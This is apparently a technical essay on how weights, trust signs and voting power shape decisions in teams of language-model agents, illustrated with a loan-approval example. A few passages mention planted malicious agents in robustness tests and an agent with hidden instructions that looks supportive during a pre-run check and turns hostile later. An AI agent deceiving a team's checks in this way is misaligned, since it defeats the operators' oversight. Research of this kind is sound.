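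Three agents linked by three minus signs also fail the test, but in this case the test is too strict. On a four-option exam question, three agents can choose three different options, so every pair conflicts even though no sign is mislabelled. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) describes a looser condition called weak balance, which allows three or more mutually opposed camps and rules out only loops with exactly one negative link. Weak balance suits multiple-choice questions, while strict balance suits yes-or-no questions, where three answers can't all differ.

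SIGMA uses the strict logic when it passes messages along, so an opponent's opponent counts as a supporter. Suppose three agents answer A, B and C. The direct comparison marks every pair as opponents, but on the second pass the formula treats the agent that chose C as a supporter of the agent that chose A, because both oppose the agent that chose B. This can happen with SIGMA's default of two passes, and three of its six benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, where agents can split this way.

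SIGMA still scored highest on all six benchmarks, which also covered maths and programming. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, it averaged 89.2%, compared with 84.0% for a single model and 88.5% for G-Designer, the best of the other team methods. The scores on the GPQA science questions are oddly low for models of that generation. The single model scored 46% and SIGMA 54.5%, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reached 90% on a sample of those questions when it wasn't given its peers' history.

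He and colleagues tested what the signs contributed by replacing the signed matrix with one that had no negative numbers, this time using DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy fell slightly on the MMLU-Pro exam and substantially on a programming test. On both, the largest drop came from treating supporting and conflicting messages alike during the revisions. Distinguishing support from conflict therefore seems to help, mostly while the agents are still rewriting their answers.

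They also planted malicious agents in teams of eight. Even when half the team was malicious, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than 4.1 percentage points, and the share of negative links pointing at the malicious agents rose from under 5% to over 65%. But the planted agents produced noise, weak reasoning, needless conflict or copies of other answers, so the test doesn't show that negative links can identify malicious agents that agree with each other. If four of them had agreed on one wrong answer, every agent on both sides would have had three supporters and four opponents. With links of equal strength, all eight would get the same negative weight, and the result would be a tie.

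### Agents that are worse than chance

A negative log-odds weight describes an agent's record across many cases, and estimating it requires some cases with known answers. The right correction is to find out why the agent does so badly. An operator who then fixes the agent must also reset its weight, because the old minus sign will count the agent's good advice as evidence for the opposite answer.

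Some learning rules produce this kind of minus sign from disagreement alone. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations of 100 agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent keeps a number for every other agent, and treats that agent's statements as informative if the number is positive and misleading if it is negative. When an agent hears a statement from one it distrusts, it learns the opposite.

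These agents never see a correct answer. A listener trusts a speaker more when they agree and less when they disagree, so disagreement gradually leads it to believe that the speaker is worse than chance. The population then tends to split into two camps that trust their own members and distrust the other side, with random initial differences determining which camp each agent joins. Yet the same rule is optimal for a single learner with a single teacher.

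The simulated agents were simple linear classifiers, but a language model reacted in much the same way when the researchers tested it one step at a time. They gave it records that favoured one conclusion and told it how often an analyst had been right on twenty earlier questions. They measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer before and after the analyst gave a view. In 94.7% of 550 measurements, the model's opinion shifted in the direction the learning rule predicts. In a separate experiment on trust, the figure was 86% of 712 measurements. Caticha and colleagues leave open whether whole groups of language models would split into camps.

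An operator who finds a negative trust weight needs to know whether the system learned it from outcomes or from disagreement. If it came from disagreement, the weight is not evidence that the agent is bad.

### A good forecaster with a negative weight

Correlated errors can produce a minus sign even when every agent is competent and each one's accuracy is known exactly. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) describes the classic setting, which is combining two forecasts of the same quantity into one.

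Call the forecasters A and B. Neither is biased, so their errors average zero. A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and B's have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Give A the weight w and B the weight 1 − w. The variance of the combined error, which is its average square, is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4 + 2w(1 − w) × 0.8 × 1 × 2

It is smallest at

w = (4 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33

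which leaves −0.33 for B. The variance is then 0.8.

B's forecast is right on average, but it is subtracted because B tends to make the same errors as A, only larger. When A is 1 too high, B is on average 1.6 too high, so the gap between them suggests the direction of A's error. The best combination starts from A's forecast and moves away from B's by a third of the gap. If the true value is 100 and A and B forecast 101 and 101.6, the combined forecast is 100.8.

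The minus sign on B's weight doesn't measure B's accuracy, because the sign can change while the accuracy stays the same. B's best weight would be +0.14 if the correlation were 0.2, and zero if it were 0.5. An operator who takes −0.33 to mean that B is unreliable, and so sets B's weight to zero and uses A alone, raises the error variance from 0.8 to 1, because this discards the information in the gap between A and B. Changing B's weight to +0.33 and cutting A's to 0.67 raises the variance to 1.6.

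In the lender's system, the debt agent could get a negative weight for this reason if each agent estimated the probability of default and two of them ran on the same model. A reviewer can tell this case from an agent that is worse than chance by checking the agent's record on its own. B's forecasts, for example, are informative even without A's.

Still, the operator has good reason to distrust the minus sign. The calculation assumed that the correlation is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. If the true correlation is 0.4, the weights 1.33 and −0.33 give a variance of 1.51, much worse than using A alone. They give a lower variance than A alone only when the correlation is above about 0.69.

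Forecasters usually ignore negative weights or set them to zero. *Too similar to combine?*, a study of the practice, finds that negative weights emerge when someone combines highly correlated forecasts with similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very imprecise. Setting negative weights to zero reduces that imprecision, but a cutoff somewhat below zero is often better. On a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, the study's method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. An operator with thousands of past cases should probably leave a weight like B's alone, while one with fifty could reasonably set it to zero.

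### Critics

Many teams of language models include an agent told to find fault. The minus sign on its link describes the role that agent was given, and its objections are informative only if it sometimes doesn't object.

Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants would default, and a critic objects to 90% of them and to 60% of the applicants who would repay. The chance of default rises only from 10% to about 14% after an objection, and falls to under 3% when the critic doesn't object. A lender that treated every objection as a veto would turn away 63% of all applicants, most of whom would have repaid. Reversing the critic's sign would be just as mistaken, because the system would then count its objections as recommendations. The lender would do better to measure how often the critic objects to each group and set its weight accordingly.

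The effect of an objection on the agent that receives it also matters. In an argument graph, a formula fixes how much an attack weakens a statement. For agents that influence one another over several rounds, Shi and colleagues describe two standard rules. An agent moves toward the opposite of its neighbour's view under the opposing rule, and away from its neighbour's view, wherever that view lies, under the repelling rule.

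An operator can't predict the effect of adding a minus sign without knowing whether the system follows the opposing rule or the repelling rule. Suppose two agents have a negative link and both favour a loan, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.4 on a scale where positive numbers mean approval. With a link strength of 0.2, one step of the opposing rule moves them to 0.56 and 0.16, so both become less keen. One step of the repelling rule moves them to 0.88 and 0.32, which widens the gap. In the long run, the opposing rule brings them to +0.2 and −0.2, while the repelling rule drives them apart without limit. In a larger group where positive links connect everyone, agents under the repelling rule still settle on their average view if the repulsion is weak, but repulsion above a threshold drives their views apart.

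### Signs that do not fit together

Under the opposing rule, the outcome depends on the whole pattern of signs. A network has structural balance if its agents can be divided into two camps, with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them. One camp may be empty, in which case every link is positive. The mathematician Frank Harary proved that a network has structural balance exactly when every closed loop contains an even number of negative links.

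Altafini (2013) showed in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions* that agents can reach a form of agreement even with negative links, in which all of them hold views of equal strength but some are for and some against. For connected networks whose links work in both directions, this happens if and only if the network is balanced. In an unbalanced network, every view decays to zero, whatever the agents thought at the start.

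One of Altafini's examples is a triangle, which can represent the lender's three agents. The income and debt agents have a positive link of strength 1. The credit-history agent has a negative link of strength 2 to the income agent and one of strength 4 to the debt agent. The triangle is balanced, with income and debt in one camp and credit history in the other. If the agents start at +0.9 for income, +0.3 for debt and −0.6 for credit history, income and debt both settle at +0.6 and credit history at −0.6.

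If the link between debt and credit history changes from −4 to +4, all three agents drift to zero, and the group has no opinion on the loan. The positive links require debt to match both income and credit history, while the negative link requires credit history to be the opposite of income. These requirements can all be met only when all three agents are at zero.

An operator who notices the collapse can restore balance by changing any one of the three signs. The choice matters a great deal:

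| Correction to the unbalanced triangle | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt–credit history back to minus | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Income–credit history to plus | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Income–debt to minus | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the lender then takes a majority vote, it refuses the loan under the last correction and approves it under the other two. All three corrected networks are perfectly balanced, so a test for balance can show that something is wrong with the signs but not which sign to change.

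Whether reversing a link upsets the balance depends on the shape of the network. If agents are linked only to a central hub, there are no loops, so any pattern of signs is balanced and reversing one link just moves that agent to the other camp. In a densely linked group, nearly every link is part of a loop, so reversing one can upset the balance. Altafini simulated 1,000 agents in two camps and changed a few signs. The views decayed to zero, but slowly, so an operator who reversed a link and watched for only a few rounds might conclude that it had done no harm.

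### A balance theory for language models

*Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026) applies this mathematics to teams of language models. It defines an agent's view as the log-odds that its model puts on one word over another, such as "proceed" over "halt". A link between two agents is positive if one reinforces the other and negative if one criticises the other.

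Defining the view this way makes it measurable, at least for anyone who can read the model's word probabilities. The framework also includes a check to run before the agents start. An algorithm follows the links to sort the agents into two camps, one at a time, and reports a fault if any agent would have to be in both. Altafini had already pointed out that balance is easy to test even in large networks, so it is mainly the application that is new. Javed sensibly warns that an agent with hidden instructions can look supportive during the check and turn hostile later.

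The framework has to assume that each agent's position can be reduced to one number, that the links stay fixed, and that the randomness in a model's output is noise that averages out. Javed acknowledges that the results may not hold if the randomness is strong or agents drop out. The weakest assumption is probably that criticism always pushes its target toward the opposite view by a fixed amount. A real critic may point out that an income figure is two years old, and a new figure would resolve the objection.

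The mathematics also has errors that matter to anyone using it to set signs. Javed writes the rule of motion once for each agent and once for the whole group, and the two versions move agents in opposite directions when links are negative. If two agents that criticise each other both start at +1, one version drives them upward without limit and the other pulls them to zero. The paper also claims that unbalanced groups diverge or oscillate forever. Under the group version, which is the same as Altafini's, they decay to zero, and so does one of Javed's own examples, a compliant writer paired with a harsh critic. The equation therefore doesn't explain the endless loops of argument that some teams of language models may well fall into.

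In this model, raising one camp's expertise would do nothing to end a deadlock between two camps, because the expertise weights don't appear in the rule for how agents' views change. Another theorem wrongly states that a balanced group will converge on one shared answer as long as the camps' total expertise differs, but its proof leads to two opposed camps. A shared answer also couldn't last unless it was zero, because any agent with an incoming negative link would immediately move away from it.

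The experiments don't resolve the theory's problems. On school maths problems, one Llama-3-8B agent got 78.1% right, a majority vote of five got 84.5%, and a team of five using Javed's repair method got 92.4%. A team in which every agent criticised every other got 0% because it never settled on an answer. This is presumably due to how the test scored unfinished debates, since stopping the debate and taking a vote would surely have got some answers right. Unlike the agents in the majority vote, those in the repaired team talked to each other for about 14 rounds, and the system adjusted their weights when they got stuck. There is no score for the same team with the repair switched off, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting the weights and how much from the conversation.

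## Does a large weight mean a large influence?

In a weighted vote, an agent's influence is often far from proportional to its weight. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the side with more than half the total weight wins. Any two of them make a majority, so the agent with 0.02 has exactly as much power as the others. With weights of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24, the first agent decides every vote and the other two have no power.

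### Voting power

Councils whose members hold unequal numbers of votes have the same problem, and political scientists often measure each member's influence with the Banzhaf index. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, define the index as the probability that a voter is decisive if every vote is an independent coin toss.

In the first example, each agent faces two others, who can vote in four ways. If those two agree, they decide the outcome. They split in two of the four cases, and the remaining agent is then decisive, so every agent has an index of 1/2. In the second example, the first agent is decisive in all four cases and has an index of 1, while the others have 0. If one agent has a weight of 0.4 and three have 0.2 each, the first has an index of 0.75 and the others have 0.25. The first agent therefore has twice the weight of each of the others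 but three times the power.

John Banzhaf used the index in 1965 to show that weighted voting on a county board in New York was unfair, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*. A member can have votes but no power. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, and the last member's two votes can never change the result.

In the lender's system, the credit-history agent has an index of 1 at its original weight of 0.6. If its weight is lowered to 0.3, each of the three agents has an index of 1/2. Any credit-history weight between 0.10 and 0.40 gives that equal split, so weights of 0.11 and 0.39 produce the same decisions even though they look very different on a screen.

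The mismatch between weight and influence shrinks in large teams. Gelman and colleagues checked the US Electoral College, where 51 jurisdictions have between 3 and 54 votes each, and found that the power of each was within 10% of what its share of the votes would predict. Weights are also easier to interpret in systems that average scores instead of counting votes. If an agent with a weight of 0.6 raises its score by 10 points, the average rises by 6. But an agent that gives nearly every applicant the same score has little effect on who gets a loan, whatever its weight.

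The weak point of the index is its assumption that votes are coin tosses. Gelman and colleagues tested that assumption against American and European election results and rejected it, and they recommend estimating power from real votes where those exist. An operator usually has the votes on record, and they can give a very different result. Suppose again that the income and debt agents run on the same model and agree on 95% of applications, while the more accurate credit-history agent agrees with each of them on 58%. The credit-history agent has a weight of 0.3, and the other two have 0.25 and 0.15. With these weights, an agent is decisive when the other two disagree. That happens on 42% of applications for both the income agent and the debt agent, but on only 5% for the credit-history agent.

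### Copies of one model

The lender might instead have seven agents, of which five are copies of one model with a weight of 0.12 each and two are different models with a weight of 0.2 each. If the five copies always vote alike, their combined weight of 0.6 decides every application, and the other two agents have no influence despite their larger individual weights. An auditor reading the table would still pick out those two as the most important, and their Banzhaf index is also higher, at 0.47 each compared with 0.22 for each copy.

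Real copies come close to this. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models approving or rejecting claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions. They estimated the latent correlation, which is the correlation between the unseen scores they assume lie behind the votes. When they sampled the same model several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote among three samples was barely better than a single sample.

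Different models are not independent either. Li and Hai put the latent correlation between open-weight models from different families at about 0.6. Their formula then implies that a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent.

A common way to express this is the effective number of independent voters. For n agents whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

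n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents, no matter how many join. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

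Better weights hardly helped. Weighting by accuracy and the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real vote and the simulated one, even when Kohli gave both methods access to the correct answers. However, "correct" meant the majority opinion of 100 people, and people disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

### Which agents fail together?

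The evidence suggests that an auditor can only partly identify shared errors from a list of which agent runs on which model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, built 20 agents by combining four models with five prompt styles, and tested them on five benchmarks. When two agents with different models and prompt styles answered separately, whether one was right had a correlation of about 0.35 with whether the other was right. Sharing a prompt style added only 0.01, so giving one model several prompt styles does little to make its errors independent. Sharing a model added 0.10, but that figure is shaky because, in the same regression, sharing a model explains almost none of the variation between pairs, although about a fifth of the pairs in such a team share one.

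Communication mattered more. Letting the agents debate added 0.12, and having each agent read all the earlier answers in a chain added 0.18. (How influence builds up over rounds of discussion is a separate question.)

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found no sign of shared failures, but they had very little data. They asked three models to read the official hazard codes for nine chemicals, ten times each. Given their separate failure rates, the two weaker models should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of one model's failures came from a single chemical, and the other's came from three out of seven, so the chance of no overlap was 4/7 even if the failures were unrelated. The researchers therefore assumed and varied the correlation in their reliability calculations rather than measuring it.

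Their study draws attention to the program that counts the votes, which appears in no table of weights. If that program failed on 5% of cases, voting would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. The only wrong result in their vote occurred when one model's call failed, the program fell back on the remaining two, and one of those left out a code.

Whether models from the same company share more errors is disputed. Kim and colleagues found that they do, and that sharing a base architecture has a similar effect. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family once they adjusted for capability. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect. It compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 whether or not the models were related. *Do Large Language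 Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong on its test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

An auditor can count copies of one model as a single voter, but can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors. The auditor has to measure how correlated the errors are, using test cases with known answers. This correlation matters even in a small team. Under a simple model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the correlation Kohli measured would lower the accuracy of a vote among three 80%-accurate agents from 90% to about 83%.

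### Weights that change with each query

So far the auditor has had one table of weights to read. Some systems compute new weights for every case, so the auditor has to examine a function that takes in a query and returns a table.

Huang and colleagues use weights of this kind in CAGE-CAL, a system that estimates how likely a team's majority answer is to be right. For each question, it represents the agents as a graph and calculates how much information each agent's node should receive from each of the others. The calculation uses the agents' answers and confidence, who could read whose answer, and how often each pair has failed together on similar questions. The link between two agents can therefore vary in strength from question to question. These weights affect the confidence estimate, not the answer, but a system could also use such weights to choose its answers.

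The obvious summary is an average, and it can mislead. Suppose the lender's system relies on credit history where there is plenty of it and on income where there isn't, and that half of the applicants fall into each group:

| | Credit history | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Short credit history | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.175 |

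The credit-history agent decides every application in the first group, the income agent decides every one in the second, and the debt agent has never decided any. The average weights would give all three agents equal power, since any two could outvote the third, but no application was ever processed with weights close to the average.

Averaging the weights separately for each group of applicants would solve the problem in this example, provided the auditor guessed the right groups. Testing the function directly, by changing one detail of an application and observing the weights, is safer. If changing only the postcode moves weight from one agent to another, the auditor has learned that the weights depend on postcode, which no overall average would reveal.

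### The dispute over attention weights

The best-studied weights that change with each input are the attention weights inside neural networks. An attention mechanism assigns each word in a text a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network uses the weighted combination of the words to produce its output. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the brightest words as the reason for the output.

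In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests of whether words with large attention weights have a large influence on a model's output. They mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before today's language models. In the first test, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the output changed. If attention shows importance, ranking the words by attention weight should give the same order as ranking them by how much their deletion changed the output. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, agreement averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the task.

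Second, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. One network had rated a film review as negative with most of its attention on the word "waste". They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and gave practically the same rating. They argued that the two sets of weights can't both be the explanation, so neither should count as one.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but disputed the second. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so inserting weights by hand for one review doesn't show that any real network would use them. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

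Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave mixed results. On three of the six tasks, a network with equal attention on every word did about as well as the original, so those tasks could not settle the question. They then trained whole networks to give the same outputs with different attention, and often succeeded, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiments. When they used the attention weights to guide a simpler model, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives on three tasks out of four. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights had evidently captured some information about which words matter. They concluded that whether this makes the weights an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

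Later work only partly settled the question. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections to the raw weights, such as allowing for the size of the vector that each weight multiplies. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that an "efficient" part of it does have a causal role in the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites a review that found the answer depends heavily on the task. Few people would now defend reading a raw heat map as a list of causes.

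How much of this applies to agents depends on whether they have read each other's answers. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble in recurrent networks came from mixing information between words. By the time the network applies its weights, what it has stored for "waste" may also contain information from every other word. In a simpler network that kept the words separate, attention matched another measure of importance (how sensitive the output was to each word) much better, at 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 in the recurrent networks. Agents that answer separately and have a formula count their votes resemble the simpler network. If they have debated first, they resemble the recurrent one, and a weight on the income agent's final answer may be a weight on something the debt agent told it. This is an argument by analogy, since neither paper studied agents.

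One test that transfers directly is to replace the weights with equal ones and see whether anything changes. Equal weights changed nothing in *POIROT*'s vote on which agent caused a failure.

### Measuring influence on a single decision

To find out what an agent contributed to one decision, an auditor can remove it and recompute. Take the loan that the system approved after the operator cut the credit-history weight to 0.3. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and score each agent by how much the result falls without it:

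| | Credit history | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Removal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Without the income agent, the total is −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15, and the system refuses. It also refuses without the debt agent. Removing the credit-history agent doesn't change the approval, so the agent with the largest weight had the least influence on it.

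The Shapley value, from game theory, uses more information. It considers every order in which the agents could join one at a time, with the system deciding again after each arrival, and credits each agent with the average change it causes. In two of the six orders, the credit-history agent arrives second and turns an approval into a refusal, so its value is −1/3. Unlike the removal score, this value shows that the agent opposed the loan. Applied to a voting rule, the same method gives the Shapley–Shubik index, which *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls comparable but not equivalent to Banzhaf's.

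The calculation needs a decision for every subset of agents, including the empty one. The values above assume that a system with no agents refuses. If it approves instead, the values become −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. An auditor who reports Shapley values should therefore state the default they assumed.

The main weakness of removing one agent at a time is that it misses the influence of redundant agents. In the team with five copies, suppose the copies refuse a loan and the other two agents approve it. Removing any one of the seven changes nothing, so every agent scores zero, although one model made the decision. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem when every agent in a team has a clone. Shapley values don't all fall to zero, but they can still mislead. Each copy gets −0.17 and each of the other two agents gets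 0.43, so the copies seem to have little influence until someone adds up all five. The simplest remedy is to remove all the agents that share a model together, which turns the refusal into an approval.

Removing each agent in turn and calculating exact Shapley values both take almost no computation for a small team when a formula counts stored votes. When the agents talk to each other, every removal requires running the team again, because the others would have written something different. For 20 agents, removing each in turn takes 20 extra runs, while exact Shapley values take about a million.

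*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removal with Shapley's method on teams of four to six agents doing planning, office work, web research and programming. Removal used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the methods that try many subsets, and its rankings usually agreed fairly well with Shapley's. Agreement was much worse on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role and removal gave most agents scores near zero.

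On the planning tasks, Lu and colleagues tried the shortcut of asking a language model what would have happened without an agent. The model's prediction differed from the real outcome in 30–52% of cases. Most of these errors were predictions of success where the smaller team failed, and GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5 mini.

An agent's influence is harder to measure on a single decision than on scores averaged over many tasks. Language models can answer differently each time, so if the full team approves a loan in only seven of ten reruns, one refusal after an agent is removed is weak evidence that the removal changed the decision. The auditor has to run the team repeatedly both with and without the agent, which multiplies the computation needed.

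The auditor also has to choose which outcome to measure and what to put in the agent's place. Lu and colleagues audited a team of medical agents by swapping each agent's underlying model for another. Swapping the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but produced the largest gain on a test of medical ethics. The ranking of agents by accuracy was nearly the reverse of the ranking by ethics. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

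## If a formula combines the agents, does changing a weight change the decision as intended?

When code applies the weights, an operator can calculate the effect of a change before making it, and for some formulas a proof establishes which way the decision will move. The change can still fail to have the intended effect, because the software may alter other weights in response or the operator may change the wrong number.

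### Side effects of rescaling

Many systems keep the weights adding up to 1. Suppose three agents with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 take a weighted majority vote. The first agent wins whenever either of the others agrees with it. The operator thinks this is too much power and fixes its weight at 0.1. The system then scales up the other two weights to 0.54 and 0.36 to fill the remaining 0.9. The second agent now has more than half the weight and decides every case alone. If it votes to refuse a loan that the other two vote to approve, the loan is approved by 0.7 to 0.3 under the old weights but refused by 0.54 to 0.46 under the new ones.

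A smaller cut to the first agent's weight would have worked better. If that weight is w, the second agent gets 0.6(1 − w), which is more than half the total weight whenever w is below about 0.17. Fixing the first weight at 0.2 would have made the other two 0.48 and 0.32, so any two agents could outvote the third.

The system could instead divide all three weights by their new total of 0.6. The second agent would then have exactly half the total weight and could no longer win alone, but the operator's 0.1 would become 0.17. No system can keep the override at 0.1, the sum at 1 and the other two weights unchanged, so the operator needs to know which of these conditions the system drops.

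Rescaling also affects systems that average scores. After the override to 0.1, a 10-point rise in the second agent's score raises the average by 5.4 points instead of 3, although nobody decided to trust that agent more.

### Argument graphs

Unlike a vote, an argument graph takes the agents' reasons into account. Its nodes are statements, including the claim to be decided, such as "this applicant will repay". Each edge shows that one statement supports or attacks another. Every statement has a base score between 0 and 1 for how credible it is on its own. In some versions, every edge also has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much one statement affects the other. A formula uses these numbers to calculate a final strength for each statement, and the system typically accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

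A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For a claim with base score b, it has three steps:

1. Multiply the strength of each supporter and attacker by the weight of its edge.
2. Combine the supporters' results x₁, x₂ and so on into S = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…, and the attackers' results into A in the same way. With no supporters, S is 0, and with no attackers, A is 0.
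3. If S is larger than A, the claim's strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A). Otherwise it is b − b(A − S).

Supporters and attackers may have supporters and attackers of their own, so the calculation starts at the outside of the graph and works inwards.

Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6, with both edge weights at 1. Its strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

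and the system accepts it. Halving the weight of the supporter's edge reduces S to 0.4, so the strength becomes

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4

and the system rejects the claim. The tipping point is an edge weight of 0.75, where support and attack are equal.

The same change can have almost no effect in a bigger graph. If the claim has three supporters of strength 0.8, halving the weight of one supporter's edge lowers S from 0.992 to 0.976 and the claim from 0.696 to 0.688. An operator who wants to reverse that decision has to weaken all three edges.

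The second step also counts repeated arguments as separate ones. Suppose the attacker still has a strength of 0.6 and the income agent argues, with a strength of 0.5, that the applicant has a steady salary. The claim's strength is then 0.45, and the system refuses the loan. If the debt agent runs on the same model and makes the same point in other words, S rises to 0.75, the claim's strength rises to 0.575 and the system approves the loan. Correlated errors therefore do as much harm here as in a vote, though a reader can see that the two arguments are the same.

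### What raising a weight is guaranteed to do

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) prove that DF-QuAD and three other common formulas have the property an operator would most want, edge-monotonicity. Raising the weight of an edge that leads directly into the claim never lowers the claim's strength if the edge is supporting, and never increases it if the edge is attacking.

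The guarantee assumes that every other weight stays the same. Edge weights don't need to add up to 1, and if a designer requires them to, the guarantee no longer holds, because raising one weight lowers others. Giving a supporter more weight can then weaken the claim. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has no attackers and two supporters, a weak one of strength 0.1 and a strong one of strength 0.9, and each edge has a weight of 0.5. The claim's strength is 0.74. If the operator raises the weight of the weak supporter's edge to 0.9 and the system cuts the other to 0.1, the claim's strength falls to 0.59.

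For an edge further from the claim, the direction of the weight's effect depends on the edges in between. If only one route leads from the edge to the claim, the operator can count the attacks along the rest of the route. An odd number reverses the effect, so strengthening an attack on an attacker helps the claim.

With several routes, the effect can change direction partway. Suppose an employer's letter, with a strength of 1, supports the statement that the applicant has just started a better-paid job. The new job supports two further statements, "income is high" and "prospects are good", and each of these supports the loan through an edge of weight 0.8. The new job also attacks the loan directly, with a weight of 1, because the applicant might not keep it. Give the loan a base score of 0.5 and the three statements in between a base score of 0, so that they get all their strength from the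 letter. As the operator raises the weight of the letter's edge, the loan's strength goes up and then down:

| Weight of the letter's edge | Support S | Attack A | Strength of the loan claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The lender approves the loan if it half trusts the letter and refuses it if it fully trusts the letter. Yin and colleagues offer no guarantee for edges like this one, but they note that many applications use tree-shaped graphs, in which each statement has only one route to the claim.

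The proof also excludes graphs with loops, which can easily arise when agents answer one another's objections. On these graphs, the calculation has to repeat until the strengths settle, and sometimes they never do. Smoothed versions of the formulas have made the strengths settle in every known case.

### Working backwards from the answer

Yin and colleagues also study the reverse problem of finding edge weights that give a claim the strength someone wants it to have. They call this the contestability problem.

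The first step is to work out which strengths a claim can have. In a graph without loops, the claim is strongest when every supporting edge has a weight of 1 and every attacking edge a weight of 0. It is weakest when the edges from its attackers have a weight of 1, the edges from its supporters have a weight of 0, and the remaining weights make those attackers as strong as possible. The claim can have any strength between these extremes. In the example with one supporter and one attacker, the range is 0.2 to 0.9, so the operator can get either decision. If the base score were 0.7 and the only attacker had a strength of 0.2, the claim could not fall below 0.56, and an operator who wanted to reject it could not do so by changing the edge weights.

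One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to calculate the range of possible results before changing a weight. A film has a rating of 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. Three statements feed directly into the rating, on acting (strength 0.168), themes (0.125) and writing (0.020, an attack). The published figures imply that these statements are too weak for any choice of edge weights to bring the rating below about 0.78. The user would have to change the film's base score instead.

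If the target is attainable, an algorithm looks for weights that reach it. For each edge, it raises the weight by 0.00001, recalculates the claim's strength, and divides the change in strength by the change in weight to get the edge's sensitivity. In the first example, the sensitivity is +0.4 for the supporter's edge and −0.3 for the attacker's, so changing the supporter's edge has more effect. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, in proportion to its sensitivity, and repeats until the claim is within 0.01 of the target. To bring the claim from 0.6 down to 0.4, it would lower the supporter's edge to about 0.5 and leave the attacker's edge unchanged, because that weight is already at its maximum.

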